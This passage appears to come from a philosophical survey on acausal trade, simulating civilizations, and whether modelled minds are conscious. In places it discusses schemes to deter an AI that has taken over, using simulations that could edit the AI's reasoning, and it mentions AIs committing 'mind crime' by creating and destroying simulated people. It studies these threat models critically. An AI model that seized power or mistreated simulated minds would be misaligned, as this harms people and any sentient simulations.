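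Survivors might also help without any deal. Greenblatt conservatively supposes that evolved species control about 1% of all resources and would use a millionth of their share to save others, whether out of kindness or for decision-theoretic reasons. That is 1 in 100 million of all resources, roughly what an AI would lose from a year's delay at Matolcsi's higher figure. At the end of their exchange, Greenblatt agreed with Soares that kindness is more likely than insurance to save anyone. If kindness alone doesn't provide enough, Greenblatt's "wild guess" is that insurance has a 35% chance of mattering given his own estimate of the risk from AI, and 20% given Soares's more pessimistic one.

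### Changing the logic inside the simulation

An AI might conclude that alignment is too hard for any species like its makers, and so dismiss the idea that a similar species that succeeded is simulating it. Matolcsi suggested several ways to prevent this. The successful civilizations could simulate societies less competent than their own, or worlds with a much smaller universe, so that the AI would suspect that more capable or richer civilizations existed outside the simulation. They could even interfere with the simulated AI's reasoning so that it underestimated humanity's chances. A real AI couldn't then trust its own pessimistic estimate. Matolcsi wasn't sure that such interference would be ethical.

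A variant from April 2025, the karma test, takes this further. Its simulators can't make 2 + 2 equal 5, but they can edit simulated minds to overlook certain mathematical truths and accept false ones instead, and adjust every observation to fit. They would alter the facts that determine which kind of agent ends up ruling the universe. One simulation might seem to show that alignment is hopeless, and another that animals no more intelligent than pigs can build a technological civilization. An agent that believed itself all-powerful would then have to decide how to treat weaker ones. The simulators would give it real resources if it was kind and somewhat less if it was harsh, but they wouldn't punish harshness severely, because they might be undergoing a karma test themselves.

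The proposal handles the case of an AI that is certain of its victory, but it raises two serious problems. An agent that can't trust its own mathematics can't fully trust the calculation behind its decision to cooperate either. The benefit to the simulators is also harder to identify. In Matolcsi's plan, they pay to save people in branches where humans failed. If it is a logical truth that pigs never build civilizations, there are no branches in which pigs rule. Simulators who already know this would be paying for the sake of a world that can't exist, so they would need a form of updatelessness that covers mathematical facts as well as coin tosses.

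The karma test also applies to humans. A commenter on Matolcsi's plan asked whether people should treat crows well in case the simulators are descended from crows. Matolcsi doubted that anyone runs many simulations to reward kindness to crows, and thought ordinary morality was reason enough to treat them well. The 2025 proposal draws the broader conclusion that people should be kind to unfortunate people, weaker countries and weaker animals. This advice is easier to accept than the argument for it, which doesn't explain why simulators who reward kindness should be more common than those who reward something else.

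## Whether the inhabitants of a model exist

In Matolcsi's simulations, some AIs would start killing people before the simulators stopped them. Whether this harms anyone depends on whether the simulated people have experiences. If they do, the plan involves real deaths. A simulator might still argue that in a large enough world the same people live and die somewhere anyway, so simulating them adds nothing. Someone who thinks a model contains experiences still has to decide what those experiences add to the world.

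### Whether the right organization is enough

Functionalists think that a mind depends on how a system's parts affect one another, whatever those parts are made of. Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, defends a precise version of this view. He describes a system's functional organization by listing its components, the states each component can be in, and how each component's state depends on earlier states of the others and on inputs from outside. According to his principle of organizational invariance, any two systems with the same organization have the same experiences, provided the description is detailed enough to determine how the systems would behave. He thinks that describing a brain neuron by neuron is probably detailed enough.

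Intuitions about strange cases don't settle whether a model's inhabitants are conscious. The philosopher Ned Block imagined the people of China exchanging signals in the same pattern as the neurons in a brain, and John Searle imagined water pipes doing the same. Both found it absurd that such a system could be conscious. Chalmers answers that 100 billion neurons do produce consciousness, which is just as surprising.

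Chalmers offers a thought experiment instead. Suppose a silicon duplicate of a man's brain would feel nothing, and surgeons gradually turn his brain into that duplicate by replacing his neurons one at a time with chips that do the same job. If his experience vanished all at once, replacing a single neuron would have switched it off, which would be unlike any known law of nature. If it faded, he would pass through a stage where he reasoned as well as ever but was wrong about almost everything he experienced. Chalmers calls the man at this stage Joe. Joe praises the bright red uniforms at a basketball game but sees only pale pink, and he complains of a throbbing headache but feels only a twinge. Chalmers thinks it much more plausible that the chips would leave the man's experience unchanged.

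In Searle's version, the patient realizes that he is going blind and wants to cry out, but hears his own voice calmly reporting a red object. Chalmers replies that a new thought such as "I can't see anything" would require some difference in how the brain works. By assumption there is none, since the remaining neurons do what they always did.

In another thought experiment, the chips change an experience instead of removing it. Surgeons give a woman a silicon backup for a tenth of her brain, with a switch between the two. Suppose the apple on her desk looks red to her with the neurons and blue with the chips. Each time the surgeons flip the switch, her experience of the apple changes, but she doesn't notice, because the rest of her brain receives the same signals as before. Chalmers finds this even harder to believe than Joe's condition.

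Schwitzgebel (2010), in *Chalmers's Fading/Dancing Qualia and Self-Knowledge*, doesn't find it absurd that introspection could miss a real change in such a case, and Dietrich (1998) argues that nothing can close the gap in the argument. Chalmers sees no point in running the experiment, because we already know that the patient would report no change. He still thinks her report would be hard to dispute as evidence, but she would make the same report whether or not her experience changed, so it is unclear what it would be evidence of. The thought experiments do show that anyone who rejects the principle must accept that people could be badly wrong about their own experience with no way to find out.

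The principle leaves open which machines could be conscious. Mogensen points out in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument* that it would still hold if only brains were conscious because the laws of nature prevented other materials from having the right organization. Chalmers is more optimistic. He imagines replacing each neuron with a tiny clerk, then having the clerks take over one another's work until a single clerk does everything and keeps written records of every component's state. If the marks on paper still depend on one another as the neurons did, he thinks the whole system has experiences, though the clerk doesn't share them. A processor updating a memory does much the same job as this clerk.

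### Simulated storms and integrated information

In 1980 Searle pointed out that nobody expects a computer simulation of a rainstorm to leave anyone wet, and he saw no more reason to expect a simulated mind to understand anything. *Universe creation on a computer* argues more generally that a digital simulation of a system is never a realization of it. If so, a simulated civilization is only a detailed description of people.

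The usual reply is that it depends on what is simulated. A simulated storm produces no water, but a simulated pocket calculator really adds. Functionalists think a simulation can have experiences in the same way that it can add, and Searle disagrees. The comparison with storms doesn't show who is right. Chalmers's argument somewhat supports the functionalists, because a chip that replaces a neuron sends real signals to the neurons around it. Searle can still object that a simulated person has no real neurons to receive such signals.

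Integrated information theory, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi proposed in 2004, gives a different reason to doubt that a model's inhabitants are conscious. According to the theory, a system is conscious to the extent that its physical parts affect one another as a whole, beyond what they do separately. Its supporters conclude that an ordinary computer has almost no consciousness, whatever program it runs, because each transistor affects only a few others at a time. On their view, a perfect simulation of a brain on such a computer would complain of pain without feeling any, although a machine with physical connections like the brain's might feel it.

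The theory conflicts with Chalmers's principle at the step where one clerk takes over everyone's work, because the physical connections change while the organization stays the same. The theory's supporters therefore have to accept that people like Joe are possible. If the theory is right, a modeler could simulate every war in a civilization's history on ordinary computers without hurting anyone, but running the same program on brain-like hardware could be an atrocity.

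### Proofs, tables and recordings

Functionalism doesn't imply that every model contains a mind. The six-line proof of Payor's lemma can show that a group cooperates, but nothing in it corresponds to the parts of anyone's brain. The same is true of a model that tracks only decisions, such as the rule "cooperate if at least 80% of possible partners would". Models become more worrying as they cover more behavior. A model that predicts one council member's vote can leave out nearly everything about her. A model that could predict her answer to any question in any situation would have all her dispositions, and the easiest way to build it might be to copy the functional organization that produces them.

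Another way is to use a lookup table. Block described a machine that holds conversations by finding each reply in an enormous list. If the council member answers 100 yes-or-no questions, there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible series of questions and answers, or about 10³⁰. A table that covers them all could behave exactly as she would, but it has nothing like her organization. Chalmers's principle only covers systems with the same organization, so it implies nothing about whether the table feels anything. The greater danger is in filling the table, because someone has to find out what she would say in each conversation, and the obvious method is to simulate her having it. Even if the table has no experiences, an immense number of simulations used to fill it could have had them.

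In the online discussion *Consciousness of simulations and uploads*, one participant imagines recording every change of state in a conscious brain, then building a second brain whose neurons follow the record and don't affect one another. The second brain goes through the same states in the same order. But if one of its neurons failed, the others would carry on unchanged, so it lacks the dependencies that make up the original's organization. Most people would take the example to show that a replay is missing something. Another participant concluded that a mind doesn't have to be run to be conscious, and that consciousness is what it feels like to be inside any consistent description of a mind.

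The answer matters to any modeler that stores results and reuses them. In the method of Cooper and colleagues, reusing results cuts the number of runs from 262,144 to 28. If looking up a stored result involves no experience, the number of experiences falls by the same proportion.

An encrypted simulation differs from a recording because it still calculates. In Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City* (1994), scientists run simulated people, called Copies, in various scrambled ways. In *The Dust Theory*, a set of answers to readers' questions, Egan considers a program that stores a Copy's states in a form that an uninformed observer could never decipher. He says one can argue that this obviously makes no difference to the Copy. Chalmers's definition supports this argument because it concerns only how states depend on one another.

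There must be some limit on how obscure the code can be. *The Tao of It and Bit* (2013) points out that with a suitable decoding language, any string of symbols, even "0", describes every possible universe. If every decoding counted, a single zero would contain all possible people. The requirement that states depend on one another excludes such decodings. In an encrypted simulation, changing one part changes later parts in the corresponding way. Changing a lone zero has no such effect, and the decoder would have to supply everything.

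Encryption could hide a painful episode from the modeler, but it wouldn't let the modeler avoid computing it. In the novel, one experimenter moves a Copy ten seconds ahead and fills in the time between afterwards. Egan concedes that this is almost certainly impossible, because working out a simulated brain's state ten seconds later would require computing thousands of states in between, in some form. An algorithm called Hashlife can sometimes skip huge numbers of steps in the Game of Life, a cellular automaton, but Egan doubts that anything similar would work for a human body. A modeler that needs the exact state of a society after a famine will probably have to compute the famine.

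### Which computations a universe runs

Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel proposed a mathematical definition of when a physical universe runs a program. Their framework, infra-Bayesian physicalism, is for agents that start with an outside description of the universe and must work out where they are in it. Kosoy explained it to Filan in *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*.

The agent has beliefs about the physical world, about what every program outputs, and about how the two are connected. Where it has no basis for a single probability, it considers a set of probability distributions. To find out whether the universe runs a program, it compares the ways the physical world could be if the program output 0 with the ways it could be if the program output 1. If these two sets of possibilities don't overlap, the universe runs the program. If they are the same, the agent has no reason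 to think it does. If they partly overlap, the size of the overlap determines how likely it is that the universe runs the program.

A person can also be treated as a program whose input is everything she has observed so far and whose output is what she does next. Suppose she has just entered a red room and will raise either her left or her right hand. If the physical world would look different depending on which hand she raises, then the universe contains her, seeing a red room.

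This definition doesn't specify how the world must depend on her choice, so a running simulation qualifies but, taken literally, so does a proof. If a modeler proves that she raises her left hand and writes this down, the note would have been different had she raised her right. A guess based on how most people behave doesn't qualify, because the note would be the same whichever hand she raised.

Now suppose the model is imperfect, and the modeler's note is right with probability *c*, whichever hand she would raise. At *c* = 0.9, the note reads "left" 90% of the time if she raises her left hand and 10% if she raises her right. The two distributions overlap by 10% for "left" and 10% for "right", or 20% in total, so the universe runs her decision with a probability of at least 80%. In general, the probability is at least 2*c* − 1. The same factor determined how much a partner gained by helping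 a modeler that copies its predicted choice. So by Kosoy's definition, a model that predicts a partner well enough for a conditional trade also runs the partner's decision, at least with some probability.

This is less alarming than it sounds, because the note settles only one decision, while a simulation of her life settles what she does at every moment. Kosoy's definition is also about which programs run, so one can accept it and still think experience requires something more. The table compares the definition with Chalmers's criterion for several models of one person.

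| Model | Does it have the person's organization? | Does the universe run her, by Kosoy's definition? |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed simulation | Yes | Yes, at every simulated moment |
| Encrypted simulation | Yes, if its states depend on one another in the same way | Yes, at every simulated moment |
| Replayed recording | No | Yes, but the original run already counted |
| Lookup table | No | Yes, for every correct answer in the table |
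| Proof about one decision | No | Yes, for that decision |
| Guess from statistics | No | No |

### New people and copies

If a model contains people with experiences, and their civilization exists nowhere else, then modeling them has made merely possible people actual. They are also no longer out of reach, since the modeler could speak to them. The modeler's responsibility for them resembles a parent's, except that it may also have chosen the diseases and wars they suffer.

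Egan now regrets that *Permutation City* treats the evolution of intelligent life in a simulation so uncritically. He thinks that anyone who did this would have to be "utterly morally bankrupt", because billions of sentient creatures would struggle and die on the way from microbes to intelligence. He doesn't think that our own ancestors' having gone through this gives us the right to inflict it on others. His objection applies most strongly to simulations that start from chemistry, which would otherwise be the best test of a theory of civilizations. Even if many of the simulated people would be glad to exist and wouldn't have existed otherwise, that doesn't justify creating lives so bad that those who live them would rather not exist, and natural selection does nothing to prevent such lives.

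If the civilization exists elsewhere, its simulated people may be exact copies of real ones. In *Quantity of experience*, Bostrom (2006) asks whether two brains in identical states have two experiences (Duplication) or share one (Unification), and he gives four reasons for accepting Duplication.

1. If Unification is true, making a copy of a brain in severe pain creates no further pain, so there is nothing wrong with making it.
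2. If the universe is infinite, as current data suggest, random processes will almost certainly produce every possible human brain state somewhere. Under Unification, nobody could then cause any pain or pleasure at all.
3. In such a universe, somebody makes every possible observation. Scientists measure the temperature of the cosmic background radiation as 2.7 K. This supports the theory that 2.7 K is correct because, if it is, far more observers will read 2.7 than 3.1. Under Unification, each possible experience occurs exactly once, so neither reading is more common.
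4. Whether someone has experiences would depend on distant galaxies. A person's brain might start producing experience at 10:32 pm, when it entered a state that had never occurred anywhere, and stop at 10:34.

A defender of Unification could accept the moral conclusions, since a view can be true even if it makes morality pointless. Bostrom answers that the question of whether there are one or two experiences gets part of its meaning from such consequences. His argument about evidence is harder to dismiss, because the case for an infinite universe itself rests on measurements, such as those of the background radiation. Anyone who accepts both Unification and an infinite universe would need a new explanation of why those measurements are evidence.

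Bostrom found only one explicit defender of Unification, the philosopher Arnold Zuboff. Zuboff imagines two identical brains at opposite ends of an operating table. A surgeon swaps their parts one by one until all the matter has changed places. If you are one of the brains, you end up at the other end of the table without having moved there, so Zuboff concludes that you were at both ends all along. Bostrom replies that there are two streams of experience throughout, however one describes who went where.

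Kosoy rejects the question. In her framework, it makes no difference whether a universe runs a program once or 80 times on the same input, because the number of copies isn't well defined. Two servers in different rooms look like two copies, but she sees no clear boundary between that case and two servers side by side, one machine that computes every byte twice to guard against errors, or a single computer with thicker wires.

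Bostrom's paper suggests where to draw the line between one mind and two. He imagines a plane running down the middle of each wire in a conscious computer, then puts insulation along the plane, and finally moves the halves apart. He argues that one mind becomes two when the insulation goes in, because from then on the halves could respond differently to different inputs. Thick wires alone therefore don't add a mind. A machine that computes each byte twice and immediately recombines the results also has only one mind, since no separate part is large enough to support an experience. Two complete servers have two minds, even if they sit side by side. This answers Kosoy's examples, but Bostrom doesn't specify how large a separate part must be or how long it must stay separate.

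Bostrom's approach also implies that there can be fractions of minds. Suppose a computer's parts each give the right output only 99% of the time, but one long run happens to go perfectly. The run would contain an experience if the parts were reliable, but would only imitate one by accident if they acted completely at random. Bostrom finds it implausible that experience would suddenly disappear at some exact level of unreliability, so he concludes that there can be, say, 0.85 of an experience. A fractional pain feels the same as a whole one, but there is less of it in the same sense that there is less pain when one person suffers than when two do.

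This also weakens the argument about Joe. His experience could fade in quantity while keeping its quality, so he would still see bright red and wouldn't be wrong about anything. Bostrom notes that this doesn't refute Chalmers's principle, which might be true for other reasons.

If a modeler runs the same painful hour 1,000 times on reliable computers with identical inputs, Bostrom's view implies 1,000 hours of pain. Unification and Kosoy's framework imply one hour, or no additional pain if the same hour already occurs elsewhere. The views differ in this way only about exact copies. A model can correctly predict 90% of a partner civilization's decisions without matching anyone's brain neuron for neuron. Its inhabitants would be new people who resemble those in the partner civilization, and their pain would be new too, unless the world is so large that their exact states also occur somewhere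 else.

### When every possible world exists

Some views imply that every possible civilization exists somewhere. Lewis (1986), in *On the Plurality of Worlds*, defends modal realism, the view that every possible world is as concrete as ours. On his account, "actual" works like "here" and only indicates which world the speaker is in. Tegmark's Level IV multiverse also implies that every possible civilization exists.

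In *The Mathematical Universe* (2007), Tegmark argues that a computer simulating a universe doesn't have to compute its history step by step. It could store the whole history at once, as a four-dimensional object, and the inhabitants would feel just as real. The laws of physics compress the data so much that a complete description might fit on a memory stick. Tegmark finds it absurd that the existence of this stick could affect whether the universe it describes is real. Someone running a simulation would then be studying a universe rather than creating it.

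*The Tao of It and Bit* objects that the contents of the memory stick mean nothing without a language to decode them. That language needs a description in another language, and so on forever, unless there is already a reality behind the descriptions. This is a good reason to doubt that a memory stick contains people. It is a weaker objection to Tegmark's main claim, because he thinks mathematical structures exist whether or not anyone describes them.

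According to Egan's dust theory, which he invented for *Permutation City*, the moments of a mind could be scattered across space and time like dust, in any order, and the mind would still experience them as a continuous life as long as the right states exist somewhere. The theory treats causation as nothing more than correlation between states, which is its answer to the objection that one state must cause the next. If the theory is true, every Copy's life continues after its computer shuts down, and the computer was never necessary.

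Egan doesn't take dust theory very seriously, though he hasn't heard a convincing refutation on purely logical grounds. He objects that our universe is too orderly. If every arrangement that contained observers were real, observers surrounded by chaos would outnumber those in a lawful world by billions to one. This objection assumes that all arrangements count equally, and it no longer works if simple, orderly worlds count for much more. One participant in the discussion *Getting over dust theory* ignores scattered minds because nobody can interact with them. That would excuse anyone from trying to help scattered minds, but it wouldn't excuse a modeler from helping the people in its own computer, because it can interact with them.

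Even if everything possible exists, a model might add weight to the lives it contains. Tegmark leaves open whether a universe exists "more" when somebody also runs it on a computer. Suppose it does, weights add up, and anything in the modeler's world has a weight of 1. The table shows how simulating a civilization would change the weight of its people's lives.

| Weight of the civilization's own world | Total weight without the simulation | Total weight with it |
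|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.001 | 0.001 | 1.001 |
| 0 (it exists nowhere else) | 0 | 1 |

The simulation doubles the weight of a civilization as prominent as the modeler's own and multiplies that of an obscure one by about a thousand, but it adds the same weight, 1, in every case. If what matters is how much suffering the modeler adds, simulating a miserable civilization is equally bad whether or not its people exist elsewhere.

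### "They exist anyway" as an excuse

The alternative is that modeling adds nothing, because the total amount of experience across all worlds is fixed. The philosopher Robert Adams raised this as an objection to Lewis: if every possible evil occurs in some world whatever anyone does, there seems to be no reason to avoid causing one. Lewis replied that people don't mainly want to improve the sum of all worlds. The website ePhilosopher summarizes his reply as saying that people can wish not to cause evil themselves without idly wishing that other worlds were different. Lewis thought the objection would be a problem only for a utilitarian who cares about nothing but the total.

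On Lewis's view, the modeler has no excuse, because the simulated people live in its own world and it caused their suffering. But a civilization that trades acausally is in a weaker position than most people to give this reply. It gives up resources to help things go well in places it can never causally affect, so it clearly cares about more than what it causes.

Such a civilization has a different reason to reject the excuse. If it gives up resources so that there will be more art in distant galaxies, it assumes that its choices affect how much art there is. If the total of what exists is fixed, the trade gains it nothing and it has no reason to build the model. Otherwise, suffering inside the model can add to the total. The same holds for an updateless agent in the Level IV multiverse. It can't change how much weight each world has, but its algorithm's output affects what happens in the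 worlds that contain the algorithm, including whether they contain simulated famines.

The excuse would also apply to torturing a neighbor, since the torturer could say just as truly that the same torture happens in another world. If it doesn't excuse that, it is hard to see why it should excuse torturing people in a computer. The only version that avoids this problem is the claim that exactly repeating a computation that already runs elsewhere adds nothing, while running a new one does. To use that defense, a modeler would have to know that the same lives exist elsewhere in every detail, which it can't check for a distant civilization.

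The mathematics of Kosoy's framework implies something close to the excuse. An agent can be certain that the universe runs a program, but never that it doesn't, because a more detailed description of physics might reveal the program. For all the agent knows, something smaller than quantum fields encodes large numbers of suffering people. The agent also judges every option by its worst case. If it disliked a program, the worst case under every option would be that the program was running, so the dislike could never affect its choices.

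Kosoy therefore requires that an agent never regard an additional running program as a loss, which she calls the monotonicity principle. Such an agent can't want to avoid running the program of someone who wishes they didn't exist, so it would have no objection to simulating a miserable civilization, even one that existed nowhere else. Kosoy describes the principle as the weirdest and most controversial part of the framework and says she doesn't yet understand it well. Her definition of which programs a universe runs may still be useful to a modeler that wants to avoid creating suffering, but the modeler would need another theory to decide which programs not to run.

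## Checking a model for minds and keeping them out

A modeler that wants to avoid creating suffering has to decide which programs not to run, perhaps before anyone has explained consciousness. Yudkowsky raised this problem in 2008 for an AI that tries to predict the people around it. The most accurate model of a woman may be detailed enough to be a person too. The woman would say she is conscious if asked, so an accurate model of her must output the same answer, perhaps for the same reasons. The AI may therefore kill someone if it deletes this model after finding a better one.

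Yudkowsky thinks the harm depends on whether the model is a person, even if it is a different person from the one it represents. An efficient predictor might calculate with probabilities over many possible versions of someone instead of simulating one exact individual. He doesn't think this guarantees safety, because the calculations could still resemble a mind closely enough to be one.

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom called the mistreatment of minds inside a computation "mind crime". *Superintelligence 12*, a reading guide to the book, gives the example of an AI that simulates humans to study their psychology and then quickly destroys them. An AI might also create such minds to blackmail someone, or to make outside agents unsure whether they are simulated, as Matolcsi's plan does.

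Yudkowsky also warns about models of whole civilizations, which an AI might build because its decision theory gives weight to alien simulations that contain agents like itself. He asks readers to imagine learning that they live inside a superintelligence that is working out how life might evolve on an Earth-like planet, and that it is about to shut them down because they aren't producing enough useful information.

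A modeler has no right to delete these people just because they wouldn't have existed without the modeler and would feel no pain. Parents likewise have no right to kill their children painlessly, even though the children wouldn't have existed without them.

### A test that may err in only one direction

Yudkowsky's proposed safeguard is a nonperson predicate, a test that returns either "definitely not a person" or "don't know" for a given program. It may return "don't know" for any number of harmless programs, but it must never return "definitely not a person" for a program that is a person. The modeler can therefore do without a complete theory of consciousness if it knows some property that every person must have and has a reliable way to show that a program lacks it.

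Allowing the test to answer "don't know" makes the task much easier. No program can decide for every other program whether it halts, but it is easy to write one that clears programs without loops and answers "don't know" about the rest. The hard part is clearing enough models for the test to be useful. A test that clears nothing is perfectly safe, but it stops all modeling. The reference page *nonperson predicate* gives a slightly more permissive rule, "Rocks are okay, everything else might be a person", which is just as useless. The table compares these with other simple tests, including two for rule 110, a cellular automaton that can carry out any computation.

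| Test | Could it clear a person? | What the modeler could run |
|---|---|---|
| Clear nothing | No | Nothing |
| Clear only rocks | No | Nothing that predicts a partner |
| Clear rule 110 on a ring of ten cells | Almost certainly not | A pattern with only 1,024 possible states |
| Clear rule 110 from any starting row | Yes, if any program can be a person | Any program at all |
| Clear programs that don't claim to be conscious | Yes, if someone edits out the claim | Nearly any simulation, after a small change |

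Yudkowsky makes the same point about gravity. A large enough system of bodies moving under gravity could in principle work as a computer, and that computer could run a person. A test therefore can't clear every gravitational model in advance, even though simulating the orbits of a few planets seems harmless.

Searching for accurate models makes any gap in the test more dangerous. Suppose only one in a million of the programs that pass contains a person, but those programs predict partners best. A modeler that chooses the most accurate passing program will then choose one that contains a person. Yudkowsky expects this to happen even if only approved kinds of program are allowed, since a model approved as "gravitational" might secretly encode a human.

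A limit on a model's size is a more promising test. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, tentatively propose that significant consciousness requires significant computation and complexity. If so, a modeler could safely run a short proof or a statistical model with a few types of civilization, while a simulated council would exceed the limit. They acknowledge that many theories, taken literally, imply that even very simple systems are conscious to some degree, but they think those theories, or the literal readings of them, could be wrong. The limit would have to apply to the whole computation, because a modeler could otherwise split a simulated person into a billion small programs that each pass.

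Asking a powerful AI to design the test could itself create minds. Yudkowsky warns that an AI asked what humans would say about personhood after thinking for a thousand years might simulate those humans, so a civilization would need a working test before it could safely ask for one.

One participant in the reading group for Bostrom's book would count an AI as a qualified success if it mistreated simulated people only until it was mature enough to see that this was wrong. He reasons that delaying the AI to fix the problem might let a much worse one take over first. Yudkowsky objects that a fast AI could do tremendous harm before it matures. A mature civilization with no dangerous rival has less excuse for such harm, because its own philosophers can spend the thousand years thinking.

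### Consciousness indicators

Researchers who study existing AI systems instead look for indicators of consciousness. In 2023, Butlin, Long and colleagues derived 14 indicators from five scientific theories of consciousness. Each indicator is a feature that a conscious system should have if one of the theories is right. For example, one theory associates consciousness with a limited-capacity workspace whose contents are available to the rest of the system. They concluded that no AI system at the time was conscious, but that there was no obvious technical barrier to building one with the indicators. *Identifying indicators of consciousness in AI systems* (2025) presents the method as a way to adjust one's confidence that a system is conscious.

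How much to adjust depends heavily on one's assumptions. Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026), in *From cacophony to hierarchy*, sort theories of consciousness by which level of description is decisive: behavior, computation, physical causal structure, the living organism, or the organism together with its environment. Their calculated probability that current language models are conscious ranges from below 0.01 to about 0.8. They present this range to show how much the assumptions matter, not as an empirical estimate. They also describe the Digital Consciousness Model, which combines 13 views of consciousness with more than 200 indicators. According to this model, the evidence is against consciousness in the language models of 2024, but not decisively.

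*Can we assess consciousness in AI?* criticizes the 2025 proposal more fundamentally, arguing that a computational indicator can never have better empirical support than the biological mechanism scientists measured in human brains. It concludes that every familiar marker of consciousness is absent, ambiguous or question-begging in AI systems. According to *We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind* (2026), a system could have a remarkable number of indicators without being a unified subject, or be one without fitting any current theory. Something important might also depend on a physical property of the machine that inspecting its software would not reveal.

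A nonperson predicate can safely fail to clear an unconscious system that has many indicators of consciousness. The danger is in clearing a conscious system that has few, and such systems are likely to be more common among minds unlike ours. Suppose a modeler thinks a program has a 10% chance of being conscious, then finds that it has none of the indicators, and that 90% of unconscious programs also have none. If only one in 1,000 conscious minds has none, the chance that the program is conscious drops to about 1 in 8,000. If one in five has none, the chance drops only to about 2.4%.

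Nobody knows which figure is right for aliens. The indicators come mainly from research on humans and other mammals, and Chandaria and colleagues warn that the theories may treat incidental features of human minds as essential. They cite a proposal to validate tests on clear cases and then extend them one population at a time. The tests could move from human adults to infants, other mammals and perhaps octopuses. Simulated aliens would be many steps further away, with no agreed cases in between.

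Unlike someone studying real aliens, a modeler can inspect every step of its own program, but inspection before the run may reveal little. Chandaria and colleagues report that training gives language models a core of components, absent before training, that jointly carry information none of them carries alone. Similarly, a simulation that starts from chemistry contains no minds at first, and its code would describe only molecules. If inhabitants evolved later, the program as a whole might still resemble a planet more than a person, so the modeler would have to check its parts as well.

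Tests on a running program come too late to prevent the creation of a mind. They also have to distinguish experience from accurate imitation, since a good model of a partner describes the partner's feelings whether or not the model itself feels anything. In one test that partly avoids this second problem, researchers insert a known concept directly into a language model's internal state and ask whether it notices anything. Some models detect and identify the concept more often than they would by chance. This is better evidence of self-monitoring than any learned description of feelings, though self-monitoring is only one indicator of a mind.

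Indicators are therefore too weak to show that a program has no mind, but they could still guide a modeler who is unsure. *When Should We Protect AI?* (2026) groups indicators into five dimensions relevant to welfare and derives specific protections from thresholds and degrees of evidence. A modeler could similarly take greater precautions with programs that have more indicators.

### Precautions when the answer is "don't know"

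The safest option is to reason only about types of civilizations. A civilization can often estimate how many others love art, and what trades they would accept, without representing any individual. Yudkowsky suggests a similar restriction for early AIs, which would model other minds using only a narrow class of simple agents that almost certainly aren't sentient. But reasoning about types doesn't help if the modeler gets its statistics by simulating a million detailed histories, because those simulations carry the same risk of creating minds.

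If the modeler has to predict particular choices, it can leave out the deliberation behind them. For instance, it might assume that a council accepts any deal worth at least twice what the council gives up. This rule ignores the members' arguments to one another, so it will do poorly on close votes. The modeler also can't use it to tell whether the council's choice depends on the modeler's own. But in evidential cooperation, the modeler already does the relevant deliberation itself. If it has independent grounds to think that the council reasons similarly, it can treat its own decision as evidence about the council's, and it doesn't need a second mind to reason on the council's behalf.

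A modeler can also add detail gradually and stop as soon as its test no longer shows that the model is free of minds. Whether the model is accurate enough by then depends on the trade. In the earlier example, a model that was right 60% of the time was accurate enough when the modeler's help was worth 100 to its partner, but not when it was worth 2. Stopping early is less useful for a simulated history, because generations of simulated people will have lived and died by the time their civilization's lasting values are visible.

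If the model may already contain people, the modeler can store them instead of deleting them. Yudkowsky suggests this, and Bostrom and Shulman propose preserving copies of early AIs so that their makers can compensate them later. They regard resuming a stored emulation of a human brain as survival, much like waking from a coma. A deterministic program's starting state and inputs are enough to recover a person, but only by running her whole life again, including whatever she suffered, so it would be better to store her final state. Storage doesn't undo pain she has already felt, and if nobody ever resumes her, she is no better off than if the modeler had deleted her.

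The modeler should also give any inhabitants acceptable lives, even though this makes its predictions less accurate. Suppose half of all civilizations have a devastating war early in their history. Of these, 80% come to care most about suffering, and 30% of the others do. The true share is then 55%, but a modeler that simulates only peaceful histories will estimate 30%, however many it runs. It could correct the estimate if it knew how war changes values, but the obvious way to learn this is to simulate wars. The modeler can get some evidence from its own history without creating new victims.

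Actors might reduce this bias. Bostrom and Shulman think well-off digital actors could permissibly play characters who suffer, as human actors do. A contented digital person could similarly try to predict what a starving council would decide. Bostrom and Shulman would not permit "method acting" in which a comfortable actor's mind creates an inner character who suffers. Ruling this out would again require a test for minds, this time in what the actor imagines.

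A civilization would have to enforce these precautions on its own members, because anyone with a large enough computer could ignore them. Bostrom and Shulman suggest digital inspectors with full access to private machines. An inspector would report only whether a crime was taking place, then discard its memories of everything else.

### What partners would object to

An acausal trader has a further reason to take these precautions, because some of its partners may care about suffering wherever it occurs. In Oesterheld's example, the suffering reducer gains from trading with art lovers if 100*q* > 1 − *q*, where *q* is the probability that any given civilization is of the other type. Now suppose that every civilization has to model its partners before it can make the deal, and that each one's modeling causes suffering that the reducer counts as *m* units. The condition becomes

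100*q* > 1 − *q* + *m*.

At *q* = 0.1, the deal is worthwhile for the reducer only if *m* is below 9.1. The reducer counts all of *m* because it cares about suffering in the art lovers' computers as much as in its own. So even art lovers who are indifferent to suffering have a reason to model carefully, since otherwise they could lose the suffering reducers as partners.

A partner that can predict what a distant civilization will offer may also be able to predict how it will work out that offer, even though nobody can inspect the civilization's computers. Bostrom and Shulman argue that other civilizations with large digital populations may judge humanity by how it treats early digital minds, and they see both moral and prudential reasons to take this into account. The modeler might also be living in someone else's model. If those running that model reason as the modeler does, the modeler's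 decision to treat its own inhabitants well is some evidence that they will treat the modeler well.

### Consent to being modeled

Critch's proposed norms about boundaries suggest that a modeler should also ask for consent. But a model runs on the modeler's own computer and changes nothing in the partner's world, so it is unclear whether it crosses the partner's boundary. Any people in the model have their own boundaries, though, and a modeler crosses those by reading or editing their minds. Critch also proposes that someone who is allowed to influence other people's beliefs should give them true and helpful ones. Simulators who run the karma test impose false mathematics on people who never agreed to be influenced.

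The partner might well consent to being modeled, since a civilization that hopes to trade gains nothing if nobody works out what it wants. But it can't consent on behalf of the people in the model, who are different individuals. They bear the risks of the simulation and may get none of the gains from the trade.

A merely possible person can't consent to being created, because there is no one to ask until the modeler has created her. The modeler could try to predict what she would say. A general argument is enough in extreme cases, since hardly anyone would agree to a life of torture. In less obvious cases, an accurate prediction might require making the same detailed model of her that she was supposed to consent to.

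The modeler could instead create her in comfortable conditions, explain the situation and ask her permission to continue. Her agreement would cover only the rest of the simulation, and knowing about the simulation might change how she behaves. Selection would also distort the results. If the modeler asked 100 simulated civilizations and only the five most agreeable said yes, it would learn mostly about agreeable civilizations.

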